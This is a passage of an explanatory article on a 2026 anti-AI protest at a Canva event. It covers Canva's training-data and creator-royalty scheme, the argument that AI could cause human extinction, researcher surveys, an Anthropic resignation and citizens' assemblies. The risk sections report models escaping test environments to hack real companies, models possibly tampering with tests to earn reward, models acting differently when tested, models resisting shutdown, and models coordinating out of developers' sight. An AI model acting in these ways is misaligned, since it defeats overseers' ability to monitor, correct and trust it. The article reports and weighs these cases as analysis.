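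Testers also have to confirm that they hold the rights to everything they upload. If a tester uploads somebody else's illustration of a fox, Canva relies on the tester's confirmation that this is allowed, and nobody asks the illustrator for permission.

### What contributors agree to and what they earn

Canva's library depends on Canva Creators, who apply to supply templates, illustrations or photographs in return for royalties. Clark told City AM that template makers "can opt in" to AI training. However, when Canva announced its payment scheme in October 2023, it said creators could opt out, according to ABS-CBN's *Canva launches new AI-powered design apps, $200-M fund to pay creators*. A later Canva help page, *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026), fits the opt-out account better. It tells contributors where to find their "AI/ML opt-outs", which they would not need if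 Canva excluded their work from training until they agreed.

This resembles the opt-out plan that British artists fought in 2025, but objecting is much easier inside Canva because a contributor has a contract with one company and can do it in one place. However, Canva treated leaving work in the library after the January changes as accepting them, so a contributor who disliked the new agreement had to remove the work that earned her royalties.

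The same agreement bars contributors from uploading AI-generated content. This protects them from people flooding the library with generated pictures, but not from Canva's own image generator, which any user can open instead of searching the library.

Under the payment scheme, Canva promised $200 million over three years. Contributors who let Canva train on their work would get an initial bonus and then monthly payments for as long as the company used it. Canva did not announce rates. In an interview reproduced in techyes' *Canva magic studio ai design new tools* (2023), Adams told The Verge that payments would depend on factors such as how much a person had contributed and how often people had used their work.

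The $200 million is less generous than it sounds. Spread evenly, it is about $67 million a year. That was about 3.9% of Canva's annualised revenue when the company announced it, according to the Australian news site Startup Daily, and is less than 2% of the $4 billion a year that Canva was making by 2026. Canva also described the money as "content and AI royalties". If this includes the ordinary royalties that contributors would have earned anyway when people used their templates, the new money for AI training could be much less than $200 million.

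Canva does not appear to have published how much it has paid, how many people it paid or what a typical contributor received. The three years ended in October 2026, a few weeks after the protest, so the company should now be able to give a final figure. Until it does, the scheme is evidence that Canva accepted a duty to pay some of the people whose work trains its models, but not that it has paid them well.

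### Whose work is missing from the scheme

Adams also told The Verge that Canva had not trained the October 2023 Magic Studio tools on its contributors' work. This was meant to reassure them, but the tools had still been trained on other people's work. OpenAI had trained the model behind Magic Write on public web pages, according to BCcampus, and the writers of those pages had no claim on the $200 million.

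The same problem arises with Leonardo's pictures. Leonardo built its service on Stable Diffusion, the model at the centre of Getty's lawsuit, and later released its own model, Phoenix. Adams told Goldman that Leonardo had trained Phoenix on "publicly available" data and on works with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under certain conditions. But "publicly available" only means that anyone can see a work, which is also true of the fox on the illustrator's portfolio site. Goldman pointed out that there was no proof that the data excluded copyrighted works from the web. Canva does not seem to have published a list of sources since.

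Because of this uncertainty, the University of Edinburgh tells staff in its guide not to use Canva's AI-generated content in open teaching materials. Canva itself warns users in its AI FAQ that some results "may resemble existing designs". It offers large business customers an indemnity, promising to cover them if somebody sues over a generated design. This makes the tools safer to buy, but it doesn't help an artist whose work was in the training data unless she can afford to sue.

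Canva is stricter about its own material. Its *Usage policy* for outside software developers bars them from using its data or "design structures" to train other AI models. Canva clearly thinks that designs are valuable as training data and that their owner should decide who uses them. The illustrators are also asking to decide who uses their work.

The charge of exploitation is therefore weakest for people who contribute to Canva's library, because they have a contract, a way to object and at least a promise of payment. It is stronger for artists outside Canva, who have none of these, although nobody can show whose work is in the training data while Canva and its suppliers do not disclose the details. A defender of Canva could fairly add that most companies that use OpenAI's models know just as little about the training data, and few have set up any scheme to pay creators.

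### "Automate the tedious, keep the craft"

Canva's executives mostly answer a different complaint, that AI takes away people's work. "AI is most powerful when it augments human creativity, not replaces it," Adams wrote after the April launch, according to Mediaweek's *Canva’s AI 2.0 push turns design tool into workplace rival*. When The Rundown AI asked him whether design teams would shrink, he replied that the real story was "every team in a company suddenly having design capability they never had before". He expects the best designers to stand out through judgement and empathy once anyone can make something that looks polished.

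He also denies that Canva wants to remove people from the process. In September he told Gordon that users can't simply "hit send" on what AI produces, and that Canva aimed to bring in the "human element" and get "beyond AI slop", the careless generated material that now fills much of the internet. Canva's usage data supports him to some extent. He said the biggest surprise in it was how much people want to stay in control of the result.

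However, the people in control do not have to be designers. Adams's examples are a marketing coordinator, a sales lead and a founder preparing a pitch at 11 at night, who can now produce designs "without waiting on a design queue". If enough of the requests in that queue disappear, the company needs fewer designers, even if nobody planned to replace them. Adams may still be right that total demand for design will grow and that much of the new work would never have reached a professional, but he gave no figures for either claim.

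The slogan about tedious work is most convincing for tasks that few designers would miss. In July 2026, for example, Clark said that Affinity could use Claude to rename hundreds of layers in a document. But clients pay for other tedious work, such as adapting a poster to a dozen sizes, and beginners have often earned their living from it while learning the craft. Adams says the roles that will matter are creative strategy and looking after a brand, which are usually senior jobs.

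Canva has already made a similar change among its own staff. In 2025, some months after urging employees to use generative AI, it let go of 10 to 12 technical writers and had its engineers write the documentation with AI instead. Clark told City AM that this was "not about AI replacing people".

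## The warning that AI could cause human extinction

Even if Canva paid every artist generously, any danger of human extinction from AI would be just as large. The idea is also much older than image generators. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of the codebreaker Alan Turing, wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that people would be safe only if it stayed docile. For decades, few people other than some philosophers and computer scientists took an interest in the idea.

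### The argument in four steps

The usual argument for the warning has four steps:

1. AI systems come to exceed human abilities in most areas that matter, including AI research.
2. The goals these systems pursue differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. People do not notice the difference in time, or cannot correct the systems or switch them off.
4. The systems gain enough power for the difference to kill everyone.

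Extinction by this route requires all four steps. If someone gives each step a 56% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, multiplying the four chances gives about 10%. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets one in 10,000. Their estimates for each step differ less than sixfold, but their results differ about a thousandfold, which helps explain why well-informed people give such different figures.

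### Whether AI will exceed human abilities

The best evidence for this step is how fast AI has improved. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic and profits if people believe this, but forecasts by people outside the companies have turned out too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

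A sceptic can reply that code and mathematics are unusually easy for AI to practise. A program runs or fails, and software can check a proof, so a model can try millions of times and learn from each result. Running a company or a laboratory gives slower and less clear feedback, so AI might improve much more slowly at those tasks. This is a serious objection to the forecast that AI will be superhuman at everything within a few years, but it weakens the overall argument less. AI research is largely code and mathematics, and AI that speeds up this research could then improve at other tasks.

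### Whether its goals will differ from the intended ones

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs they like and adjusting the model to produce more of them. They do not write a goal into it the way a programmer writes a rule. A model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to write good programs, or might learn to tamper with the tests. Both earn the reward, and the developer may not be able to tell which one the model has learned.

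In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developers were testing the models' hacking skills and had asked them to hack something, but not a real company. The incidents show that training doesn't reliably make a model respect limits, but not that the models had a lasting goal of their own, let alone a wish to harm people.

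The companies point out that more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If that continues, the gap between intended and actual goals will shrink as AI improves. They also hope that future models will work out how to make their successors safe. But they accept that when a powerful model doesn't follow its users' intentions, the consequences can be worse. Some of their safety staff are not reassured. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

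### Whether people could correct it

A capable AI system with nearly any goal has some reason to stop people from turning it off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can finish almost any task more easily if it is still running. It would also have a reason to behave well while people are watching. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that models "know when they're being tested". If they do, good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave after testing.

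The summer's events also showed how much a developer can miss. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it found out only after its models had attacked Hugging Face.

Still, OpenAI did find out, and both companies paused some of their testing and added monitoring and safeguards. Models run in data centres, where staff can cut the power, and many small failures would probably come before a fatal one. The chance to learn from those failures is probably the best reason for optimism. If AI improves slowly, developers can correct their mistakes between one generation of models and the next, but if a model becomes far more capable within months, they may learn little from the early failures that helps them prevent later ones.

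### Whether it could kill everyone

Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, imagined "a swarm of agents" taking down power plants, and also mentioned biological threats and attacks on banks. Companies and governments could also hand an AI system control of money, factories or weapons because that is cheaper or faster than leaving people in charge, so the system might not have to seize power.

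However, killing everyone is much harder than causing a disaster. Eight billion people live almost everywhere on Earth, including on remote islands. AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment, so an AI that killed those people before robots could take over would lose the support it needs to run. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ability is different from power, and that society can limit the power it gives to AI even if it can't limit AI's ability.

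People who fear extinction often answer with a comparison to chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can predict that he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the danger just because nobody can describe the attack. But chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI system would start without an army, a factory or a body. Of the four steps, this one has the least direct evidence. Models have broken into real computers, but there is no comparable evidence that they could go from there to killing every human.

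### What surveys of researchers found

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Its 2022 survey had 738 participants. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

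These two answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts put the questions to different random groups, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that the numbers depend heavily on wording. Both questions also cover permanent disempowerment, in which people survive without any say over their future. The medians therefore estimate the chance of either outcome, and extinction alone must be less likely.

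Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and the medians were again 5% to 10%, depending on the question (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Only about 15% of those contacted replied, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to do so, the same problem as in the surveys of artists who had lost work. Machine learning researchers also have no special training in forecasting, although Todd's comparison suggests that they have recently done better than professional forecasters on AI.

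Median answers don't show how divided the field is. In the 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, while a quarter gave this no chance. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work that made modern AI possible, told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Hinton and Bengio consider the danger serious.

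Campaigners sometimes use higher numbers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told PauseAI (2026) that if companies build a superintelligence, "most experts" put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent. His figure should be higher than the survey answers, because those also cover futures where nobody builds a superintelligence. But the surveys did not include his question, so they do not show that most experts would agree with him.

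### From a one-sentence statement to Downing Street

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, did not explain how extinction would happen and proposed no law, so people who agreed on little else could sign it. It made the warning respectable, but it is not evidence for any of the four steps.

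Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for something more definite, a halt to the development of the most advanced models. That year Alistair Stewart organised the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller told the local paper Westminster Extra (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). In February 2026, more than 300 people joined a march that PauseAI held with Pull the Plug and others.

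On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his seven posts had 169 million views five days later, 28 times as many as an earlier well-known resignation from OpenAI received.

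Coxon's accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. He considered the safety work at both companies inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what a company under pressure would do later.

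Coxon seems to have been sincere. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, but Coxon had little to gain from this. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company of irresponsibility too. It is less clear what he knew, because his main claim was about what his colleagues believe, and people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to take jobs at these companies.

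Some of those colleagues confirmed the claim. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, by 2036, at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon had written that AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030. Some reports merged this with Hubinger's estimate. Westminster Extra, for example, wrote of a 10% chance by the end of the decade.

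Within four days of the warning, more than 70 British parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). PauseAI told Westminster Extra that huge numbers of people were joining, and the paper reported tens of thousands of sign-ups. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who had put her degree on hold, helped to organise an emergency protest, Huck reported.

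Campaigners then gathered outside Downing Street to demand government action. Foot, who quotes Miller from the protest, dates it to Tuesday 15 September, but IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) gives Wednesday 16 September. Foot's date is somewhat more likely, because his paper interviewed the organiser and printed pictures of the crowd, while IBTimes UK used a stock photograph. If he is right, the protest took place on the most likely date of AI Vision. No source connects the two events, but the warning about extinction had been in the news for days when Canva held its event that week.

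Louise Haigh, Burnham's deputy, told a trade union congress in Brighton on the Tuesday that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those developing the technology. She offered to work with other countries but did not promise the pause the campaigners wanted. In November, about a hundred protesters repeated the warning at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco on the day its shares began trading, according to AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026).

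### New evidence in autumn 2026

In the spring, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, shortened its forecasts of how soon AI will exceed human abilities. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group revised its forecasts again, and everyone on the team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By the team's definition, this milestone is reached when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

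An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, changed their minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near 1.3, there is little speed-up to explain, and if it is near 3, even the new forecast may be too slow. Lifland and colleagues admit that their hurried modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that these would overturn the conclusion.

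The new forecast supports the claim that AI will soon exceed human abilities. It contains no evidence about whether such systems would have harmful goals or could kill everyone, but if it is right, researchers have less time to learn how to correct them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, went further, warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

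There is less evidence about oversight. Axios reported in September that models are becoming harder to monitor as they improve, and that this was part of why Coxon resigned. If that is right, people are less likely to notice a dangerous model in time. But the report included no measurements, and it concerns current monitoring methods, which researchers may improve.

Frontier developers have slowed down a little. In July more than 1,300 of their employees, including some senior researchers, signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

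The pauses show that leading developers can choose to stop for a while, but not that extinction is likely. A company has good reason to investigate when its models break into other people's computers, whatever it believes about extinction. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so it had clearly not concluded that it should stop.

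### Why anyone would take this complaint to Canva

None of this evidence is about Canva. On its *About Us* page, Pull The Plug objects to "a handful of US tech companies" but gives no reason for choosing Canva, which is Australian.

One answer is that frontier developers need customers, and Canva helps supply them. It pays for some of their models and puts AI in front of 265 million people, many of whom would never have chosen an AI company. Since 2025 people have also been able to make Canva designs from inside ChatGPT and Claude, which makes those assistants more useful. Canva may also make frontier AI seem normal when campaigners want people to be alarmed. A teacher who knows AI as a button that finishes her worksheet may find it hard to believe that related technology could kill her.

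The argument against applying this warning to Canva is that the company does not build the systems in question. A model that detects a slogan overlapping a bottle will not escape human control. Miller told Westminster Extra that PauseAI was "just asking not to develop the next generation of AI", and Canva could agree to that without changing its plans. If Canva stopped buying from OpenAI and Anthropic, they would lose one customer among many. Canva is also building its own models to depend less on them.

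The opposing answer is stronger on the question of responsibility. Canva contributes to the danger only slightly and indirectly, as do thousands of other companies that buy AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have offices in London, so activists who wanted to confront a developer could have protested at one of those instead. But AI Vision gathered a hall full of AI buyers, which is a reason to protest there even if Canva bears little of the blame for the risk of extinction.

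## How Pull the Plug formed and joined the two complaints

Harry Atkinson used to be a story editor in the film industry, where workers have their own reasons to worry about text generators. He started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer. Ecohustler's *Frieda Lurken* records that after co-founding Extinction Rebellion she campaigned with Defend Our Juries and Heat Strike, so she brought long experience of street protest to the new group.

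The group is small, and its team page lists five people by first name only: a content lead, a campaigner, a fundraiser who also campaigns, a technician who built the website "without using AI at all", and Harry, presumably Atkinson, who handles media. Lurken is not listed. After the group's first march, a commenter on an online forum complained that the website did not name any organisers. Giving first names is an improvement, but it is still limited disclosure for a group that wants powerful companies to answer to the public. The fundraiser seeks money from members, foundations and individual donors, but the group does not appear to have published how much it has raised or which foundations have given.

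Pull The Plug says it is not "anti-AI". The group explained its name on an early version of its home page, which survives as a copy on another website: "We're not pulling the plug on AI." It said its target was "a handful of AI billionaires" who make decisions for everyone else, and acknowledged that AI was helpful for spell checks and DIY tips. Some supporters are more hostile to AI. A musician at the February march told Transformer that AI should need a licence for each legitimate use, and another marcher carried a placard cursing it.

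### What the group has written about extinction

On that early home page, Pull The Plug grouped its complaints under jobs, young people and the public. It objected that AI copies the art and articles of people "who weren't asked permission and who didn't get paid for their work". It worried about teenagers who use chatbots for mental health support, and about discrimination by AI in the courts and the police. It came close to the extinction complaint in one sentence, where it warned that experts fear what would happen if AI "goes rogue" after becoming part of essential infrastructure. By December 2026, Pull The Plug had removed that sentence, and its home page listed only harms it says people already suffer.

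The group's clearest statement on extinction is hostile to the people who warn of it. On 8 October, about three weeks after AI Vision, its website published an attack on Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic in September. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called predictions of extinction "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful. He complained that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger had given no evidence and had barely explained how AI would kill everyone. He also suspected that talk of catastrophe hides everyday harms such as copyright theft and helps companies that are about to sell shares.

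Jones is right that journalists often repeat a round number without asking where it came from. He is less convincing about motives, since Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did. He also goes too far in writing that there is no evidence, given that AI models had broken into real companies' computers that summer.

In the same article, Jones called the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", citing the examples of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure. He apparently fears a disaster that falls short of extinction. The activists at AI Vision had protested against extinction, so they either disagreed with Jones or put the danger more strongly than he would. They may also have been responding to the news of Coxon's warning. A small movement without a formal programme can easily include people with all of these views.

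### How a citizens' assembly works

The group's main demand is that the government pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. This would leave the assemblies, rather than the group, to decide which danger matters most.

To form a citizens' assembly, organisers write to thousands of randomly selected households, then draw members from those who reply so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides and question them. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks, and then vote.

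Ireland used this method on abortion, a subject its politicians had avoided for decades. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, which spent five weekends on the constitutional ban. In April 2017, 64% of those voting recommended that abortion should be available without a woman having to give a reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban, a result close to the assembly's vote.

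The Irish assembly only gave advice, however, and Pull The Plug wants "binding" decisions. This is difficult in Britain, where Parliament can make or repeal any law and cannot stop a later Parliament from reversing its decisions. The nearest precedent is the 2011 referendum on the voting system, in which the public voted no. Parliament had passed the new voting rules in advance, in an Act that required a minister to bring them into force if the public voted yes. It could do this because it knew exactly what a yes vote would mean, but it cannot write an assembly's decisions into law before the members have met.

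Parliament could pass an Act requiring ministers to use their existing powers to carry out the assembly's decisions, and to introduce a bill for anything that needed new law. MPs could still reject the bill, so "binding" would mostly mean that party leaders had publicly promised to accept the result, which would make ignoring it embarrassing but not illegal.

Governments often ignore assemblies. In 2020 a British climate assembly commissioned by six House of Commons committees recommended taxing people more the more often they fly, but ministers did not adopt the idea. Extinction Rebellion had made an assembly on climate one of its three main demands, so Lurken had good reason to insist on a "binding" assembly this time. Transformer notes that assemblies are a common demand of protest movements and have "rarely made much headway".

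The Irish case suggests that an assembly has a better chance of influencing policy when politicians want help with a decision they are afraid to take alone. British ministers are in a somewhat similar position on copyright, where they have dropped their preferred option without choosing another, and they might welcome an assembly's answer. They are much more committed to building data centres, so an assembly's vote against those would probably not change their policy.

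Another objection is that most people know too little about AI to decide on it. This is a better argument against a referendum than against an assembly, whose members have weeks to learn and can question experts. It matters a lot who picks the experts, because members who heard only from Jones would reach very different conclusions about extinction from members who heard only from Coxon.

A British assembly would also be more useful for the complaint about training data than for the one about the danger of more powerful models. It could decide that AI developers must disclose their training data, and Parliament could make that law for companies that operate in Britain. But Parliament could not stop a company in California from training a more powerful model. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes an assembly that represents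 humanity as a whole and is independent of national governments. She thinks it could slow frontier development where slogans cannot. Such an assembly would suit the danger better than a British one, but no parliament could make its decisions law everywhere.

Before Pull the Plug existed, someone had already petitioned Parliament for an urgent citizens' assembly on AI with binding recommendations, citing both job losses and extinction. The petition closed on 24 September 2025 with only 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

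### The march of 28 February 2026

Pull the Plug first came to public notice through the March Against the Machines, which it held with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development. In its invitation, PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups and promised that it would be legal and that the organisers would liaise with the police.

People gathered at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road. They walked through King's Cross to Meta, then to Google DeepMind and Google, listening to speeches at each stop and briefly holding up traffic on a main road. According to Pull The Plug's sign-up page, *March Against The Machines*, the day would end with free food and a discussion at St George the Martyr, a church in Bloomsbury.

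The other partners were Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes; Blaksox, which works for global equity for Africa and the Global South; and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Global Action Plan, which had coordinated protests against data centres that weekend, gave its support.

Not all of the speeches were about AI. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports that Rachael Kent of King's College London, who had won £1.5 billion from Apple on behalf of 36 million App Store customers, spoke about misinformation and the power of digital platforms. Tom Stoneham, a philosopher at the University of York, compared the 50 gigawatts of electricity that developers wanted for about 140 new data centres with Britain's peak demand of 45 gigawatts on the coldest day that February. Developers often ask for more power than they end up using.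 Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI internationally and had left the AI industry after 12 years, spoke outside DeepMind. "We do not agree on everything," he told the crowd, but he said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

Three picture-book authors and illustrators were also there, and told Transformer that AI was scraping their work and replacing them. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything".

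The two main groups brought different demands. Pull the Plug wanted binding assemblies. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to support a "pause in principle", meaning that each would stop if every competitor stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. The pause is conditional because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a rival. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support such a pause, though one marcher recalled his exact words as "I think so". The coalition put both demands to the government in one statement, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

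The discussion in the church resembled a citizens' assembly. People sat at about a dozen tables, talked about their worries and possible remedies, and reported back to the room. But they weren't selected by lottery, as members of a citizens' assembly are, so the results could only represent people who had chosen to spend a Saturday protesting against AI companies. One table reported that its members all agreed on a single point, that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Canva announced something similar for its own software nine months later.

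### How many people marched

Transformer estimated that 300 people were there at the peak, and PauseAI said on the day that there were "more than 300". A marcher who criticised the event in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) also guessed about 300, with 80% confidence that the true number was between 200 and 500. Real Media estimated around a couple of hundred. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, counted 100 people at the opening rally, though some people may not have arrived yet.

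In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer wrote of marching with "thousands of other people", far more than any other account reports. A text credited to the same organisation, which Salleh (2026) reposted to a mailing list in March in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, gives the number as "nearly 300". The volunteer probably exaggerated or misjudged the size of the crowd from inside it.

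The best-supported attendance figure is about 300. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including the church, so it is compatible with a peak of 300, but it seems high. If each of the dozen tables had about six people, as the critical marcher's did, only around 70 took part in the discussion, and most of them had probably marched. To reach 500, well over a hundred other people would have had to join part of the march but miss its peak.

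The march was tiny for a London protest but much larger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people. Accounts differ on how many came from each group. PauseAI's British branch later wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the two groups were there in equal numbers, while another participant guessed from online sign-ups that there were three Pull the Plug supporters for every one from PauseAI. Sign-ups are poor evidence, because each group advertised the march to its own followers.

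### From marching to interrupting speeches

Little is on record about what Pull the Plug did between the march and September. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* described it as a clear example of anti-AI feeling turning into organised campaigning online. The group's staff worked on a campaign at universities and supported local opposition to data centres, though the team page gives no dates. No report appears to describe the group interrupting an event before AI Vision, so the Canva protest may have been its first such interruption.

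Protesters had used the tactic before. On 12 September 2023, Fossil Free London interrupted Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, at CogX, an AI festival in the O2 Arena. The O2 is on the Greenwich Peninsula, where Canva most likely held AI Vision three years later. *Michelle Donelan AI speech disrupted by climate protesters* (Wingate, 2023) describes footage in which a man shouts that Donelan cares only about "oily money", security staff drag him out, and a woman then begins shouting. Earlier that day, activists had interrupted two panels that included speakers from Shell, a sponsor of the festival.

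The protesters at CogX were objecting to a North Sea oil field, not AI. They chose the event because Shell helped to pay for it, and they promised to disrupt any event that took oil companies' money. Extinction Rebellion applied the same reasoning in June 2026, when it interrupted a keynote speech at a climate science conference in Exeter because a sponsor insures oil drilling and coal mining, according to Morning Star's *XR activists disrupt Britain’s largest climate science conference* (2026). It did so even though the scientists attending were hardly its opponents. By this reasoning, an activist can protest about human extinction at a Canva event because speakers from OpenAI and Anthropic have appeared at earlier ones.

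People with complaints about AI have interrupted speeches too. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer at Microsoft, shouted at the head of its AI division during the company's fiftieth-anniversary event, accusing him of profiting from war because the Israeli military used Microsoft's technology. Microsoft fired her within days. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes a series of protests by No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign against Microsoft's sales to the Israeli military, and says that employees who join them can more or less expect to lose their jobs.

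Interrupting an event suits a small group because two or three people can do it with tickets or through an unlocked door. The organiser has already supplied the audience, the cameras and often the journalists. A march of 300 people takes months to arrange, and an AI company can easily ignore it. But activists who interrupt an event usually have less than a minute before security staff reach them, which is enough time for a slogan but hardly enough for two separate complaints.

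Campaigners against AI were slow to adopt such methods, because people worried about extinction had mostly tried to persuade developers and officials from the inside. UnHerd compares the more confrontational approach of the American group Stop AI to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* recommends learning from the climate movement, but warns that copying another movement's methods without adapting them "just doesn't work".

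Pull the Plug has a personal link to the climate movement through Lurken. But nobody has reported who planned the action at AI Vision, and heckling is much older than the climate movement, since suffragettes were interrupting British politicians in 1905.

### Whether the two complaints compete for attention

Critics of AI have long fallen into two camps that distrust each other. People who work on present harms, such as biased software or copied art, often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself has imposed on the public the story that AI could destroy humanity. People who fear extinction reply that a danger to everyone alive deserves priority, even if that is unfair to people such as illustrators.

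Lurken told Transformer there were "good points on both sides". She wanted to talk about both what AI is doing to people now and "less likely but very serious scenarios", and thought neither had to detract from the other.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophe for humanity, some saw headlines about present harms such as bias, and some saw headlines about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked them how worried they were about different risks. If warnings of extinction are a distraction, people who have just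 read about catastrophe should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worries about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes summarised the result as people putting current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that her choice of words suggests any bias she had ran against the extinction camp, which makes a result in its favour more believable.

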